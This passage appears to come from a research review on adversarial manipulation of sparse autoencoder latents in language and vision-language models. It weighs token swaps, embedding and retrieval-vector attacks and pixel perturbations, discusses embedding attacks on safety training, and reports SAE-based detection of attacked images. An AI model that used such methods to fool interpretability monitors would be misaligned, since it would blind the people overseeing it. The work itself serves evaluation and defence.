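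If the model and its SAE are public, an attacker can run the search on their own copy and type the result into someone else's copy. This can fail because the tokenizer may split the typed text into different tokens from the ones the search found. For instance, if "Newton" is a single token, nobody can enter it as "New" and "ton". A hosted service may also place its own instructions before the message, which changes the activations at every later position. If the model is closed, the attacker cannot target a particular latent and has to rely on text found on another model also working on this one.

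The author of a document controls less, because they don't know what will come before it in the prompt or what the user will ask. Text before the document can affect latents inside it, but text after it cannot, because attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones. Li and colleagues switched off the latent for words such as "hurled" by changing an earlier word, but they ran the search with the preceding text fixed. Their results therefore do not show how often such a swap would still work if the preceding text were different.

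Li and colleagues argue that input changes are a more realistic threat than activation changes because an adversary can manipulate raw inputs much more easily. They have in mind what earlier writers called an adversarial context, in which the person who supplies the input or the explanation wants to mislead the person who relies on it. They are right that inputs are easier to change, since almost anyone can edit text. But their search uses the model's gradients and the SAE's weights, so the attacker they tested needs access to both, or needs to get the text from someone who has it.

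### Systems that accept vectors

Fort objects that token access is not the only kind that matters. Some retrieval systems encode passages from a database and join the resulting vectors to the prompt's activations without turning the passages into tokens, so whoever controls the retrieval pipeline can change the activations directly. Multimodal models similarly insert image embeddings between the embeddings of text tokens.

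The argument is strongest for the operator of such a pipeline, or for someone who breaks into it. A person who contributes a passage to the database controls only its text, which an encoder turns into vectors. Many systems paste the retrieved text into the prompt, so even their operators work with tokens.

Changing an image falls between changing tokens and changing embeddings. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker can move each value up or down by 8 of its 256 levels, each has 17 possible settings, or about 4 bits. That makes over 600,000 bits in total, compared with 15.6 for a token in Fort's experiments. But Fort's estimate of how much one embedding controls does not carry over to images, because he measured freely chosen vectors and the image encoder limits which embeddings the pixels can produce. Attackers don't need the target model's weights, because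 they can optimise the image on public image models and rely on the attack transferring.

### Holders of open weights, developers and auditors

Someone who holds a model's weights can perturb its embeddings at will. If no SAE exists for the model, they can train one, although its latents may not match those of someone else's SAE. But the perturbation affects only their own copy of the model. If other people use that copy, the holder can mislead them more simply, for example by changing the weights or the reported latents. An embedding attack is therefore rarely the best choice for a malicious holder of open weights, and is mainly useful for measurement.

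Beyer and colleagues take this view of embedding attacks on safety training. They call them impractical for real-world attacks, because most threat models assume that the attacker can only supply text, but recommend them as a fast way to estimate robustness. (They also note that some hosted models let users write the beginning of the model's answer. This gives the user more positions to fill, but still only with text.)

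Developers and auditors search over inputs for other reasons. Graham and colleagues want to find, before a model is deployed, the contexts that cause problems. Cardoso and colleagues search for the text that most activates a latent to learn what it responds to. Li and colleagues suggest that their attacks could help filter out latents whose interpretations are unreliable. An outside auditor may have no more access than an ordinary user, which is why some researchers argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

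Mishra and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about ordinary users from this kind of access, using activation steering as their example. A steering vector that changes a model's behaviour shows a real risk when an adversary can edit the model's activations, as with open weights, but it does not show that users of a closed model could cause the same behaviour with a prompt. They ask evaluators to report the two risks separately. The same caution applies to embedding perturbations, though less strictly, since a text can flip the same latent without reproducing the whole internal state.

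These positions are mostly compatible. Li and colleagues compare text with activations, Fort considers systems that skip text, and Beyer and colleagues assume a text interface. They would disagree only about how many systems skip text, and none of them gives a count.

### Odd tokens and fluent text

Many of the swaps that Li and colleagues found would look strange to a reader, such as "Office UITableView" in a headline. Graham and colleagues argue for fluent inputs, which they say are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, more revealing of how the model works, and more likely to represent a general pattern. Ordinary text contains odd tokens from typos or badly pasted code, but a given token will rarely appear where it would flip a latent.

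A fluent rewrite can still change the meaning. In one of Graham and colleagues' tasks, the search rewrites a sentence in a short story to make a different final word likely. In a story about a hiker who reaches a summit, the original sentence was about checking the forecast and packing extra water. The search changed it to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which made "injured" a more likely ending than "triumphant". The new sentence reads well, but it changes the story, so the model was right to predict a different ending.

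An odd token often leaves the rest of the sentence intact, which makes it easier to argue that a latent should not have changed, but the token itself is improbable. The most convincing failure would come from a natural edit that clearly leaves the concept in place. Synonym swaps are the closest anyone has come to testing such edits, but nobody has searched for the most damaging synonym.

Cross-entropy measures only part of this. Graham and colleagues concede that it favours generic sentences and repeated words, and that its value depends on the model used to compute it. It also doesn't measure meaning, so people or a probe for the specific concept would have to check that.

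### Latents under image changes

Pixels are the closest thing to a continuous input that ordinary users can change, so SAE latents in vision-language models offer indirect evidence about embedding attacks. The largest measurement is in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. They compared 800 ordinary images with 100 that three published attacks had altered to mislead the model about their content, and kept the 256 latents that activated most strongly and widely on the attacked images relative to the ordinary ones. They flagged an image if more of these latents were active on it than on 98% of a separate set of ordinary images.

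When it combined SAEs from three places in the model, this test caught 97% of attacked images on average. It caught 96% when the researchers chose the latents on one image collection, such as photographs, and tested them on another, such as medical images. It needed at least 128 latents to work reliably, so the attacks changed many latents at once. The SAE's reconstruction error, by contrast, hardly differed between ordinary and attacked images.

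The choice of layer mattered when the researchers chose latents using an older attack and tested them on two newer ones. An SAE on the layer that passes image information to the language model caught only 28% to 58% of attacked images, while one on the first block of the image encoder caught 83% to 98%. The researchers suggest that the attacks disturb fine textures in similar ways but have different effects deeper in the model.

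This is good evidence that small pixel changes can be visible to someone with an SAE even when people can't see them. It is weaker evidence that the latents are fragile, because the attacks aimed to change what the model described, which should change the latents too. The attackers also ignored the SAE, and detection rates might be lower against someone who took it into account. These latents also respond to things other than attacks. In one test, moving from everyday to medical images caused so many false alarms that only 69% of the images flagged by a single SAE had been attacked.

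Unoptimised images can have similar effects. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared latents on standard photographs with those on naturally difficult images and on images with misleading text written over them. The difficult images activated latents that are normally dormant. The researchers attribute the model's lower accuracy to this shift, but the comparison alone doesn't show which caused which. Pixel attacks therefore need to be compared with ordinary image changes, just as text attacks need to be compared with synonym substitutions.

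Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained SAEs on the language model inside LLaVA-Next, which is closer to the subject here than an image encoder. Image changes optimised to alter the model's output shifted hundreds of latents with no obvious pattern, and they did not work well with other prompts. This again fits a disturbance spread over many latents. However, the model represents images and text quite differently, especially in its earlier layers, so latents that respond to images may not behave like those that respond to words. Erasing all the image tokens after layer 12 also barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, which suggests that a latent that flips on an image token in a later layer may have little effect on the answer.

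Only *SALVE* (2025) optimised pixels for a chosen latent, and it did so in a vision network to show what the latent responds to. The search starts from random noise and raises the latent's activation, while penalising large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. At each step it also shifts, scales, rotates and crops the image, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. The search doesn't have to stay close to a given input, so, like evolutionary prompt optimisation for text, it doesn't measure robustness. None of these experiments shows how small a pixel change would flip one chosen latent without changing the model's answer.

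### What a success or failure shows

A successful token substitution shows that a real input exists on which the latent changes. Whether the change is a mistake depends on whether the concept is still in the text, and how much it matters depends on how likely the text is. A failed search shows much less, unless it was exhaustive. Trying every single-token replacement can rule out a successful one for that input, although two replacements together might still succeed.

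A successful embedding perturbation shows local sensitivity, meaning that the latent changes at some point close to the original embeddings. Showing that a prompt could cause the same change requires finding such a prompt.

A failed embedding attack is evidence of robustness only if the optimiser would have found a perturbation that works if one existed. One way to check is to rerun the attack with more steps and several random starting points. If the success rate keeps rising, the first result understated the weakness. The matched test of the two attacks provides another check, because its perturbation limit allows a token swap that is known to flip the latent. If the embedding attack still fails within that limit, the optimiser has missed a perturbation that works.

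If no perturbation of length $r$ or less at any single position flips the latent, then replacing one token with another whose embedding lies within $r$ of the original can't flip it either, because the replacement is itself such a perturbation. When $r$ is small, there may be no other token that close, so the guarantee may not rule out any replacements.

The implications of a successful embedding attack also depend on the system. If outsiders can supply vectors directly, an attacker can submit the perturbed embedding without finding a matching prompt. In a multimodal model, the attacker must still find an image that the encoder maps to the required embeddings.
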